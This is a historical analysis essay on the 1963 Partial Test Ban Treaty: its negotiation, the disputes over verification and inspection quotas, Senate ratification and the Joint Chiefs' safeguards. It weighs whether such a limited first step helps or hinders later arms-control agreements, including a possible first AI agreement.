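# The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty: stepping stone or ceiling for arms control, and what it suggests for a first AI agreement

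## What the 1963 treaty banned and what the dispute is about

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but they could still test underground. Many American sources call it the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Historians still disagree about its effects. Some hold that it opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (the NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons renounce them, and to later agreements between Washington and Moscow. Others hold that it removed the pressure for a comprehensive ban, which would cover tests in every environment, and let testing continue out of sight. Proposals for rival states to start with a narrow agreement on artificial intelligence and deepen it later raise the same question of whether a limited first step leads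 to further agreements or removes the pressure for them, and the 1963 treaty is a case whose later history is known.

### Why states test, and how others find out

A state tests a nuclear device to learn whether it works and how powerful it is. Its power, or yield, is the energy the explosion releases, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons) of TNT. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Testing 101* (2022) sorts tests into four types by location: in the atmosphere, in the upper atmosphere (above 30 kilometres), under water, and underground.

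The location of a nuclear test matters first because of fallout, the radioactive debris that returns to the ground after an explosion, often far from the test site. An explosion in the open sends debris up into the wind, while one deep enough underground leaves most or all of it in the rock.

How easily other states can detect a test also depends on where it takes place. An explosion in the air produces sound waves, an electromagnetic pulse, and particles that aircraft can collect far downwind. A state can rely on its own seismometers, aircraft and satellites to detect such tests. Arms controllers call these national technical means. When a test is underground, the rock holds back the particles and the pulse, so a distant observer detects mainly the shaking of the ground.

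Earthquakes also shake the ground, so a station can detect a tremor without its staff being able to say what caused it. A large explosion leaves a strong record for analysts to study, but a small one leaves a faint record that is harder to distinguish from an earthquake's, because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. Western governments favoured on-site inspection as the remedy, with foreign or international inspectors visiting the place of the suspicious event.

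In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how much monitoring could achieve. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified American documents, contains their conclusions. They judged that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Within months, US Air Force analysts used data from new American underground tests to argue that identification would be much harder than the scientists had thought, because more earthquakes resembled an explosion of a given size. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

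### From Castle Bravo to Moscow

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The testers expected a yield of about 8 megatons and got about 15, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A US military analysis two months later found that an explosion of this size contaminated some 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. According to the State Department history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and people on a nearby atoll fell ill with radiation sickness. One of the fishermen died, and Burr and Montford consider it certain that radiation played a role. In another incident, rain carrying debris from a Soviet hydrogen bomb test fell on Japan.

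Between 1953 and 1958, the three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests. In 1959, radioactive fallout turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library.

The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, as part of a general disarmament plan that Washington was sure to refuse. In March 1958 it announced a halt to its own tests. That August, the day after the Geneva scientists finished their report, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if Moscow and London did the same. All three governments ran some last tests in the autumn, then observed a moratorium, without a treaty, until September 1961. Meanwhile, their diplomats negotiated in Geneva, arguing over inspections for most of three years. In the spring of 1960 they came fairly close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests, with a moratorium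 to cover those. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where the leaders might have settled the remaining points collapsed.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests in April 1962. The four nuclear powers, which by then included France, carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. The Arms Control Association, which published the assessment, is an American group that campaigns for such treaties.

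The American and British governments had already offered a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, turned it down, saying he wanted a comprehensive ban or nothing.

In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and afterward both governments looked for ways to lower the tension. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, President Kennedy announced talks in Moscow. His stated aim, quoted in the *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, was still "early agreement on a comprehensive test ban treaty". He added that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. On 2 July Khrushchev reversed himself and accepted a ban that left out underground tests.

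The talks opened on 15 July 1963. Averell Harriman negotiated for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Andrei Gromyko for the Soviet Union. At the first meeting Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection, and the delegations turned to the narrower treaty. They initialled it on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October. France and China refused to join. According to the United Nations, France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

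### The text

The treaty's preamble and five articles fill less than three pages of the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964).

In the preamble, the three governments proclaim general and complete disarmament as their principal aim and say they want to end radioactive contamination of the environment. In the passage that matters most for the later dispute, they also say they are seeking "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and are "determined to continue negotiations to this end". States use a preamble to declare purposes and put their duties in the articles, and no article of this treaty sets a date or forum for the further negotiations.

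Article I bars each party from setting off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and requires it to stop anyone else from doing so there. The ban covers weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", which includes explosions for civil purposes. The State Department said civil explosions were included because nobody could tell them from weapon tests without additional controls.

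In any other environment, which in practice means underground, an explosion is unlawful if it causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state that conducts it. An underground test is therefore legal if its debris stays sealed in the rock or leaks without crossing a border. The treaty does not limit the number or yield of underground tests. It states that the debris rule is without prejudice to a later treaty banning all test explosions, including those underground, and that the parties seek to conclude such a treaty. This repeats the preamble's pledge in an operative article, though still as a statement of what the parties seek. The article's last paragraph forbids the parties to cause, encourage or take part in anyone else's tests in the forbidden environments.

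Under Article II, any party may propose an amendment, and one-third of the parties can require a conference on it. An amendment needs a majority that includes all three original parties (Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States), so each of them can veto any extension of the ban to underground tests. Article III lets any state sign, or accede later, by depositing its papers with one of those three governments. Article IV makes the treaty unlimited in duration and lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Article V gives the English and Russian texts equal authority.

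The treaty has no verification provisions. Kennedy (1963) presented this as deliberate in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a television speech he gave the day after the treaty was initialled. He said it required "no control posts, no onsite inspection, no international body" and prohibited "only those tests that we ourselves can police". The treaty therefore banned the tests that each side could detect by national technical means, which were not necessarily the tests that mattered most militarily.

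### Kennedy's first step and the routine that followed

The same speech is the classic statement of hope for the treaty. Kennedy called it "an important first step" and said it could lead to lower tension and wider agreement with Moscow, freedom from fallout, a slower spread of nuclear weapons, and some limit on the arms race. He called it an "opening wedge" against the spread of weapons. He also saw a chance to extend the test ban "to other nations and later to other forms of nuclear tests", which can only mean underground ones.

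Kennedy was careful not to promise too much, saying that no one could predict what further agreements, if any, would follow. The treaty would not reduce stockpiles, halt the production of weapons or restrict their use in war, and it would not prevent the United States from testing underground. The three delegations' communiqué, published by the American Presidency Project, also contains the phrase "an important first step", so the signatories shared that description. Two weeks later Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, wrote only of "hope that it may lead to further measures". He needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. These statements are good evidence of what the treaty's makers wanted and how they meant to defend it, but poor evidence of what it did.

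Writing forty years later, Burr and Montford credit the treaty with a significant success for public health and with suggesting the possibility of a new era in relations between Washington and Moscow. But they also judge that it "facilitated superpower nuclear arms development by making underground nuclear tests a routine event", and they see a deeper failure behind it, the failure to achieve a comprehensive ban. The CTBTO, the body that prepares for the comprehensive treaty of 1996, lists 1,517 underground tests in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, about three-quarters of all tests by states, compared with 530 in the atmosphere or under water. A minority of the underground tests took place before the 1963 treaty.

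The two statements are compatible. Kennedy had told his audience that underground testing would continue, and it did. The fact that underground tests became routine does not by itself show that the treaty stood in the way of a full ban. If the same laboratories would otherwise have tested the same weapons in the open air, the treaty moved the tests without prolonging them. Burr and Montford's judgement supports the conclusion that the treaty obstructed a full ban only if the three governments would have stopped testing sooner without it, which may well be true but needs its own evidence.

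### Two claims about a world without the treaty

The stepping-stone view is that the 1963 treaty made later agreements more likely or stronger than they would have been without it, while the ceiling view is that it delayed a comprehensive ban or made one less likely. The NPT came in 1968. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) came in 1996, thirty-three years after the Moscow talks, and has still not entered into force. This history is not in dispute, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the talks had failed.

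Much then depends on which world without the treaty one has in mind, and writers on the subject seldom spell this out. At least four are worth considering:

- The three powers sign a comprehensive ban in Moscow. Here the ceiling view is plainly right, but only if such a deal was there to be had.
- The talks collapse, atmospheric tests resume, and fallout keeps the protests alive until governments give up testing altogether. This is the world that the ceiling view most needs if no comprehensive deal was available in 1963.
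- The talks collapse, the protests continue, and they produce the same partial ban a year or two later. Since London and Washington had offered it three times already, this is hardly far-fetched, and in this world the treaty of 1963 made little difference either way.
- There is no treaty, but nobody tests in the atmosphere, because the others match the promise that Kennedy gave on 10 June. Fallout from the three powers ends all the same, and public concern may fade with it.

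The fourth case is awkward for both views. The treaty should not be blamed for quietening the public if an informal halt would have done so just as well, or credited with building confidence between the two governments if the halt would have built as much.

The two views are compatible because they mostly concern different outcomes. The treaty could have helped the NPT by giving American and Soviet diplomats a success to build on and a text to copy from, while delaying a comprehensive ban by ending the fallout that had made ordinary people care about tests. Kimball and Boese take a similar view. They write that the treaty "unexpectedly tempered public pressure" for a comprehensive ban and other arms control agreements, and drove testing underground, but also set a precedent for later treaties and gave an example of bitter adversaries pursuing a common interest. A reader who accepts both effects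 still has to decide which mattered more, which is partly a value judgment about how many years' delay of a full test ban would be acceptable in exchange for an earlier or stronger NPT.

The views conflict on one outcome, the comprehensive ban itself. If the 1963 pledge helped bring about the CTBT, that help has to be weighed against any delay the 1963 treaty caused. The preamble to the 1996 text, in the University of Oslo's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, recalls the earlier pledge. The link is real but weak, since diplomats cite many earlier documents in preambles and would probably have found something else to cite.

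### What would count as evidence

For the stepping-stone view, the most useful finds would be these:

- Records from later negotiations in which officials opened talks, or gave up a position, because the 1963 treaty had held.
- Clauses, procedures or experienced negotiators that passed from the one treaty to the next. Copied wording counts for little unless it settled something that might otherwise have blocked agreement.
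- A change of pace after 1963 that the Cuban crisis does not explain equally well. This is the hardest to show. The fright of October 1962 helped to produce the treaty and could have produced the later agreements too, in which case the treaty was an early symptom of better relations and no cause of them.

For the ceiling view, one would look for:

- Signs that a comprehensive ban was within reach in 1963 or would have come within reach a few years later.
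- A decline in protest and in government attention that starts with the treaty. A decline that was under way before July 1963 would point to some other cause.
- Promises to the military and the weapons laboratories that were the price of ratification, and that later presidents found hard to take back.
- Occasions on which officials gave the partial ban, or the needs of the underground programme, as a reason for putting off a full one.

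The number of underground tests after 1963 is not evidence for either view, because a treaty that bans tests in three environments but allows them underground will move testing underground whether it leads to a full ban or blocks one. A testing rate higher than the laboratories had planned before July 1963 would be better evidence, if one could show it. Participants' memories also call for some caution. Kimball and Boese report that forty years later, former senior officials still saw the agreement as Kennedy had described it on television. Those officials had helped make the treaty, and a memorandum from 1963 or 1965, written before anyone knew what would follow, is better evidence than their later recollections.

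## Whether a comprehensive ban was within reach in 1963

The ceiling view is strongest if the three governments could have signed a comprehensive ban in Moscow but settled for the partial one. Three decades of underground tests would then have been avoidable, and few of the treaty's claimed benefits would seem to justify allowing them. If no comprehensive deal was available, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, gave up nothing by accepting the narrower text in July 1963.

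A comprehensive ban required Washington and Moscow to agree on how to check for secret underground tests, and two-thirds of the US Senate to approve the resulting treaty.

### The experts' figures and the Air Force's mistake

At the Geneva scientists' meeting of 1958, the Americans first asked for 650 control posts and the Soviets for 100 to 110. The British delegation brokered a compromise of about 170. The scientists left open who would staff the posts and how the international control body would decide that a tremor called for an inspection. The Soviet government wanted mainly Soviet staff at the posts on its territory and a veto over inspections.

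A test series held that autumn, Hardtack II, made US Air Force analysts doubt these findings. American officials came to believe that the Geneva network would work only down to about 20 kilotons, rather than the five the experts had given. The president's science advisers announced the gist of this in January 1959. The Soviet delegation called it a diversion and refused to discuss any technical basis other than the experts' report. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had expected Moscow to see the change as "a breach of faith".

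The Soviets also challenged the analysts' inflated count of small earthquakes, rightly, as Burr and Montford note. But the count did damage before anyone corrected it. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that the United States would have to inspect every Soviet tremor equal to half a kiloton, about 1,715 a year, to have more than a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

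Another worry, separate from the earthquake count, was that a country could disguise the size of an underground test. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, had worked out that a bomb exploded inside a large enough cavity would shake the ground much less, an effect known as decoupling. According to Kistiakowsky's briefing, a 100-kiloton explosion could in theory produce the signal of a half-kiloton one. Robert Bacher of Caltech, who led a panel on the subject, was sceptical because hiding ten kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, at a cost of two to four million dollars. But he could not fault the theory, and neither could Hans Bethe, a physicist who wanted a ban. Even with correct earthquake figures, then, opponents of a ban would still have had an argument, though a less practical one.

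Project VELA, a Pentagon research programme, corrected the figures in the summer of 1962. Soviet diplomats said the new data made inspections unnecessary. Kennedy's advisers disagreed, but that autumn the administration asked for fewer inspections. So the Air Force's mistake hurt the talks most in 1959 and 1960. Because the Americans had corrected it a year before the Moscow meeting, it could have affected the outcome there only through the time and trust the two sides had already lost.

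### The near-agreement of spring 1960

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests it thought the Geneva network could monitor, including underground tests that registered at least 4.75 on the seismic magnitude scale, equivalent to roughly 19 or 20 kilotons. Moscow accepted in March, on condition that nobody test below the threshold while scientists from both sides worked on better detection. It wanted that moratorium to last four or five years. Eisenhower offered one year, against the advice of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (the agency that developed and tested American weapons).

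The leaders still had to settle two questions in Paris in May, the length of the moratorium and how many inspections to allow. They were much further apart on the number of inspections than the mood that spring suggested. The American proposal of February meant about 20 a year. The Soviet government refused to name a figure in talks below summit level. In July, after the U-2 affair had wrecked the summit, it proposed three.

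Macmillan later told Kennedy that the failure in 1960 was the fault of the American obsession with the "big hole" and the excessive inspection demands that came from it. The historian Robert Divine blamed Eisenhower for failing to overcome the divisions among his own officials. Either may be right, and 1960 was probably the best chance for a comprehensive ban. But the draft treaty was also partial, since small underground tests would have become lawful again once the moratorium ended. More importantly for the ceiling view, any opening missed in 1960 had gone three years before the Moscow talks, so the 1963 treaty did not close it.

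### How many inspections each side wanted

Macmillan suggested a fixed yearly quota of inspections in February 1959 as a way round the Soviet veto. If each side had a right to a set number, nobody would need to vote on them. Khrushchev took up the idea that May, saying that "no large number would be necessary". The two governments then disagreed about how to choose the number. The Americans insisted, in an Eisenhower-era paper that the advocacy group ICAAD has put online, that a quota must rest on "scientific facts and detection capabilities". The Soviets saw it as a political concession, whose size had nothing to do with the number of seismic events.

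The American figure of 20 inspections came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above the threshold. In the spring of 1961 the Kennedy administration offered to go as low as 12. Moscow held to three for most of that year, then in November rejected inspections altogether and proposed to rely on national technical means.

The Soviet position moved again after the Cuban crisis, when Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed he was meeting an American offer. Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, had supposedly told the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov in October that Washington would accept between two and four. Dean denied it, and the interpreter backed him, though nobody has found an American record of the conversation. Kennedy replied on 28 December that the only number Dean had mentioned was "between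 eight and ten", down from between 12 and 20 (Kennedy, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963).

Kennedy's figure of eight to ten expressly referred to on-site inspections. Some accounts mistakenly apply it to the automatic seismic stations, the sealed "black boxes" that the two sides were discussing at the same time. Kennedy took up the stations separately, complaining that the three Soviet sites lay outside the main earthquake zones, and he wanted several near Kamchatka and Tashkent. The two figures are easy to confuse because the Soviets offered similar numbers of each. In the talks of January 1963, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, they proposed three black boxes and two or three inspections a year.

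In February the United States lowered its figure to seven. *Towards a Test Ban*, an article published the following month in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, explicitly describes this figure, too, as a number of inspections. The main positions were therefore as follows.

| Date | American and British figure (inspections a year) | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
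| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| August 1962 | left open in the draft treaty | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | no figure put forward | none |

The gap that winter was smaller in private than in public. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections, and authorized William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to settle at five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. Foster's Soviet counterparts showed no interest in any number above three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one", and in April he withdrew the offer of three.

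### What a quota could catch

The difference between five visits a year and three seems too small to prevent a treaty. To see what the numbers meant, suppose that 100 tremors a year on Soviet territory remain unidentified and that five of them are secret tests. Inspectors choose which tremors to visit at random and always recognize a test.

With 20 inspections, each test has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a visit. Treating the five as independent, the chance that all of them escape is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33 per cent. The inspectors therefore catch at least one with a chance of 67 per cent. For n inspections the formula is 1 − (1 − n/100)⁵, which gives 30 per cent at seven inspections, 23 per cent at five and 14 per cent at three. (Inspectors would not visit the same tremor twice, and allowing for that adds at most about one percentage point.)

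The number of earthquakes matters as much as the number of inspections. If analysts believe there are 300 unidentified tremors when there are really 100, then 20 inspections seem to offer only a 29 per cent chance of detecting a violation, about what seven would offer with the true figure. Overcounting small Soviet earthquakes could therefore lead to a demand for more inspections.

Intelligence, however, raises the chance of catching a cheat, because it helps inspectors choose which tremors to inspect. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told officials in June 1959 that his agency could spot the earth-moving that an underground test requires, and the statistician John Tukey was working on how to choose inspections well. Suppose that such clues cut the list from 100 tremors to 25 and that all five tests are still on it. Seven inspections then have about an 81 per cent chance of catching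 a cheat, and three have about a 47 per cent chance.

All these figures assume that inspectors would recognize a test site when they visited one, and some experts doubted that. Harold Brown, scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that an inspection had a "very small" chance of success. If inspectors who visit the site of a real test identify it only half the time, seven random inspections have a 16 per cent chance of detecting a test.

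Officials had to judge how high the odds of catching a violator needed to be. Christian Herter, then acting Secretary of State, reported in March 1959 that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", and Khrushchev wrote that the possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". A government that expected disgrace if caught might well be deterred by odds of one in four. By that reasoning, a quota of five inspections, guided by good intelligence, was defensible and three was arguable. But officials in Washington never agreed on a minimum. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that members of the Kennedy administration differed over how many inspections they needed.

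### The partial ban as a fallback

Both sides had known since 1959 that they could avoid the verification problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. That January, after the Hardtack figures came in, John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested to Secretary of State Dulles banning atmospheric tests immediately and allowing underground ones until somebody solved verification. Dulles thought this politically impossible. He said Washington had to keep seeking a comprehensive treaty on American terms, even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept it, or the Soviets could break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame.

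Macmillan, who came to Washington in March, had a different objection. He wanted any break with Moscow to come over the Soviet veto, where the Western case was easy to explain. He also warned that permitting any tests would let countries without the bomb develop one underground. The treaty the three powers signed four years later had this weakness.

McCone still largely got his way. On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower, with Macmillan's support, offered Khrushchev a partial ban as a first step. It would cover atmospheric tests up to 50 kilometres, and later negotiations would extend it to other environments. Khrushchev rejected the offer as dishonest. He also turned down the atmospheric ban that Kennedy and Macmillan proposed in September 1961, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

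That November, though, Moscow proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with no inspections, and an indefinite moratorium on underground tests while the parties worked out a control system. Washington and London refused because they would have had to trust the Soviet Union not to test underground, and they had just seen it end one moratorium. If they had accepted, there would have been a comprehensive halt of a kind, but it would have relied on a promise.

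In 1962 James Goodby, an American official working on the talks, came to think a comprehensive treaty was unlikely. He described what happened next in interviews published by ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' oral histories. He and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, drafted a treaty that did not cover underground tests. On 27 August the Americans and British presented it in Geneva alongside a new comprehensive draft, and offered the Soviets a choice between the two. The Soviets refused both, and rejected the comprehensive draft because of its inspections.

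The timing counts against the argument that the prospect of a partial treaty hurt the chances of a comprehensive one. The argument is that negotiators have less reason to make painful concessions when they can fall back on an acceptable second-best treaty, and Kennedy's advisers did call the atmospheric ban a "fall-back position" in July 1962. But Khrushchev kept refusing that ban until July 1963. In the winter of 1962–63, when the two sides' proposed inspection quotas were closest, both governments therefore had reason to think that failure would leave them with no treaty at all, yet they still did not close a gap of two inspections a year.

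### The Senate and the Joint Chiefs

Kennedy needed 67 votes for a treaty if every senator voted. The Senate approved the partial treaty by 80 to 19, and it would have failed if fifteen supporters had voted no. That treaty required no inspections and had the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who set conditions that included vigorous underground testing.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were hostile to a comprehensive ban. In April 1963 they wrote that the United States could keep its superiority in weapons technology only through "an energetic test program in all environments". They also thought a treaty that banned tests of every size, however small, would invite cheating. The State Department's document list *February 1963* includes an item-by-item comment on the American negotiating position that their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, had already sent to the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara.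 By mid-June Kennedy's senior advisers were reluctant to publish their latest draft of a comprehensive treaty because they feared the Chiefs would criticize it before Congress. Burr and Montford think a treaty would have failed if the Chiefs had testified against it.

McNamara disagreed. He had told Kennedy in 1962 that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in small, powerful warheads, and in April 1963 he argued that the risk was greater without a treaty than with one. Figures on the American lead might have persuaded some senators, but the administration was unwilling to declassify them.

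On 27 May 1963 Hubert Humphrey, Thomas Dodd and 32 other senators introduced a resolution that called on Kennedy to offer Moscow a partial ban again, with national monitoring and no on-site inspections. If the Soviets declined, the United States was to seek other countries' support for the ban and meanwhile hold no tests in the atmosphere or under water. Kennedy worried at first that this would undercut his efforts for a comprehensive treaty, and he had officials repeat in public that they still wanted one. Two weeks later, at American University, he made a similar promise about atmospheric tests. The resolution showed both Kennedy and Khrushchev that the partial ban was the treaty with Senate support, though it did not show that its sponsors would have voted against a comprehensive ban, which Humphrey had long favoured.

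Goodby recalled thinking that the Senate was very unlikely to ratify a treaty with three inspections. He and his colleagues hoped that "maybe we could do five", but that too depended on being able to tell senators that inspectors would have a free hand.

### Soviet secrecy and Soviet testing

Khrushchev said repeatedly that inspectors would be spies. American officials dismissed this in public, and Kennedy assured him that he would never let an inspection system be used to gather other information. But some officials had said otherwise in private. In 1959, Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. The Soviets also had a weakness to hide in the early 1960s. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

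Negotiators could discuss protection against spying, and Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security measures while inspectors travelled to a site. Other points looked harder, such as Khrushchev's wish to confine inspections to earthquake zones. Kennedy replied that an unexplained tremor where earthquakes seldom happen was the most suspicious kind. He conceded that such a tremor might occur at a secret military installation, and said only that the two sides could surely work something out.

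The Soviet government had reasons both to keep testing and to stop. Its military had pressed Khrushchev to end the moratorium in 1961, and its weapons designers wanted lighter warheads that used less nuclear material. Yet by 1962 the United States had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union two, and many in the Soviet weapons industry complained that a partial ban would favour the Americans. By that reasoning, a comprehensive ban was better for Moscow because it would have stopped the United States from using its greater experience. Khrushchev chose the partial ban anyway. Either he disliked inspectors enough to accept a technical disadvantage, or he and his generals wanted to keep testing underground. In both cases, a few more American concessions on the number of inspections would probably not have secured a comprehensive ban.

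### Khrushchev's change of position

Khrushchev announced the change in East Berlin on 2 July 1963. He said that the West was using inspections as a cover for intelligence, and that the Soviet Union was therefore ready to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where no inspections were needed. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. State Department analysts could not tell whether he was making this pact a condition of the test ban, but it turned out that he was not.

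Why Khrushchev moved then is uncertain. In a briefing at the end of July, the CIA gave several motives: slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, isolating China, and improving relations in Europe enough to cut defence spending. Soviet nuclear scientists had also pressed him about the health effects of fallout. Goodby thought the quarrel over Dean's supposed offer had made Khrushchev wary and that Kennedy's public promise of 10 June reassured him. Goodby claims credit for suggesting that promise, so he is not neutral, but his account fits the dates.

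Kennedy and Macmillan had agreed at the end of June to try first for a comprehensive treaty and, failing that, a partial ban. They would stress the principle of inspection and avoid discussing numbers for as long as possible. On 9 July Kennedy's advisers briefly considered a compromise that would allow each side a quota of underground tests, and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, asked for authority to conclude the partial ban "on the spot" if Khrushchev agreed. Harriman and Hailsham raised the comprehensive ban on 15 July, mainly to show that they preferred it. Khrushchev withdrew every concession he had made on inspections, and the discussion petered out. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, told Kimball and Boese that he and his colleagues had tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew, whom Moscow would have needed for any serious talks about underground tests, but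 none had answered.

### Was there a missed chance?

By July, then, the Americans and British were not trying very hard for a comprehensive ban. A critic can reasonably object that they never put Kennedy's figure of five inspections to Khrushchev in person. But Khrushchev had publicly rejected the principle of inspection two weeks earlier, and he was unwilling to accept even one.

The previous winter is a better candidate for when a comprehensive ban was within reach. Talks began in New York on 14 January 1963, and the British joined after the fourth meeting on 18 January, according to the Office of the Historian. Publicly, the Americans wanted eight to ten inspections and the Soviets offered two or three, but the American negotiators had room to go lower. The Harvard Crimson argued that spring that advances in seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted, and its argument had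 some merit on the earthquake count. If Kennedy had accepted three inspections in January, Khrushchev would have found it awkward to refuse a number he had offered himself.

Goodby's account in ADST's interviews suggests why that might not have produced a treaty. The Americans asked the Soviets to describe what an inspection would consist of (how inspectors would travel, what they could do on the site) and promised to discuss numbers afterwards. The Soviets would not discuss the arrangements until Washington had accepted three inspections. To the Americans, the value of three visits depended on what inspectors could do. Khrushchev, who thought he had already been tricked once over a number, did not want to discuss the details of foreign inspections in his country before he had fixed a limit. Burr and Montford conclude that other problems would have prevented an agreement even if the two sides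 had compromised on the number.

John Trattner, who covered the earlier Geneva talks for Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, went further and told ADST's interviewer that Moscow had never wanted an effective ban. That is too sweeping, because a government that only wanted to look peaceful had no need to offer inspections in December 1962. Khrushchev called the offer a serious step taken solely for the sake of agreement, and his anger when he later withdrew it suggests that he meant this. He may have been ready for a treaty with three closely restricted inspections, but there is little sign that he would have accepted one the Senate would have approved.

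A comprehensive ban in 1963 therefore required Khrushchev to admit more inspectors, or give them more freedom, than he had ever offered, and the Senate to approve an imperfect verification system over the U.S. military's objections. Both were unlikely. Kennedy might have won Senate approval with great effort and five good inspections. The records give no reason to think he could have obtained the Soviet concession in July, and only slight reason to think he could have in January. On this evidence, the negotiators in Moscow could not have signed a comprehensive treaty instead of the partial one. If the partial treaty delayed a full ban or made one less likely, it did so through what happened after 1963.

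## The ratification bargain and the move to underground testing

The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the partial treaty on conditions, the first being a vigorous programme of underground tests. People who see the treaty as a ceiling attribute three more decades of testing to this bargain. Their case depends on whether the bargain created the underground programme or protected one that already existed.

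### What the Joint Chiefs feared

On 16 July 1963, the day after the Moscow talks opened, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told McNamara that a ban leaving underground tests legal would be "militarily disadvantageous" and that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it (*Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, 1963).

The Chiefs worried first about what the treaty would stop American weapons designers from learning. Designers would be unable to test very large devices, of 10 to 100 megatons. They would also be unable to measure some effects of explosions in the open, such as the electromagnetic pulse that might disable missiles in their silos, or to try out weapons for shooting down incoming missiles. The Chiefs thought Soviet scientists probably had much of this knowledge already. The Soviet Union had recently carried out its largest series of atmospheric tests, including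 one of about 50 megatons in October 1961.

The Chiefs also expected the Soviets to cheat. They estimated that the Soviets could explode a device of up to 20 kilotons high over remote parts of the southern hemisphere, or occasionally a very large one in outer space, and that the United States would either miss the test or be unable to prove it. They thought friendly and neutral governments would press Washington to overlook a violation even if the evidence was good.

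Yet they preferred this treaty to a comprehensive ban. Frequent enough underground tests could keep the weapons laboratories active and retain their key scientists. The United States would also start with an advantage because it had more experience with underground testing.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the treaty on 12 August in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Their verdict had changed more than their technical findings. They still believed that the United States could not overtake the Soviet lead in very large weapons, and that the Soviets could in time catch up in small ones by testing underground. But they would now accept a treaty that fell short on military grounds if it brought enough advantages elsewhere. They found those advantages in diplomacy, where the treaty might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of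 nuclear weapons.

The Chiefs' most serious reservation was political. They feared "a euphoria in the West" that would weaken vigilance and the willingness to spend money on defence. They dreaded much the same general relaxation between the two sides that the treaty's supporters hoped it would bring, and they set their conditions partly to prevent it.

### The four safeguards

These conditions became known as the four safeguards:

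- **Safeguard A:** "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, to improve American weapons in every area of military significance.
- **Safeguard B:** modern laboratories, with research programmes that would attract good scientists and keep them.
- **Safeguard C:** the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security demanded it or the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty.
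- **Safeguard D:** better means of monitoring the treaty, detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

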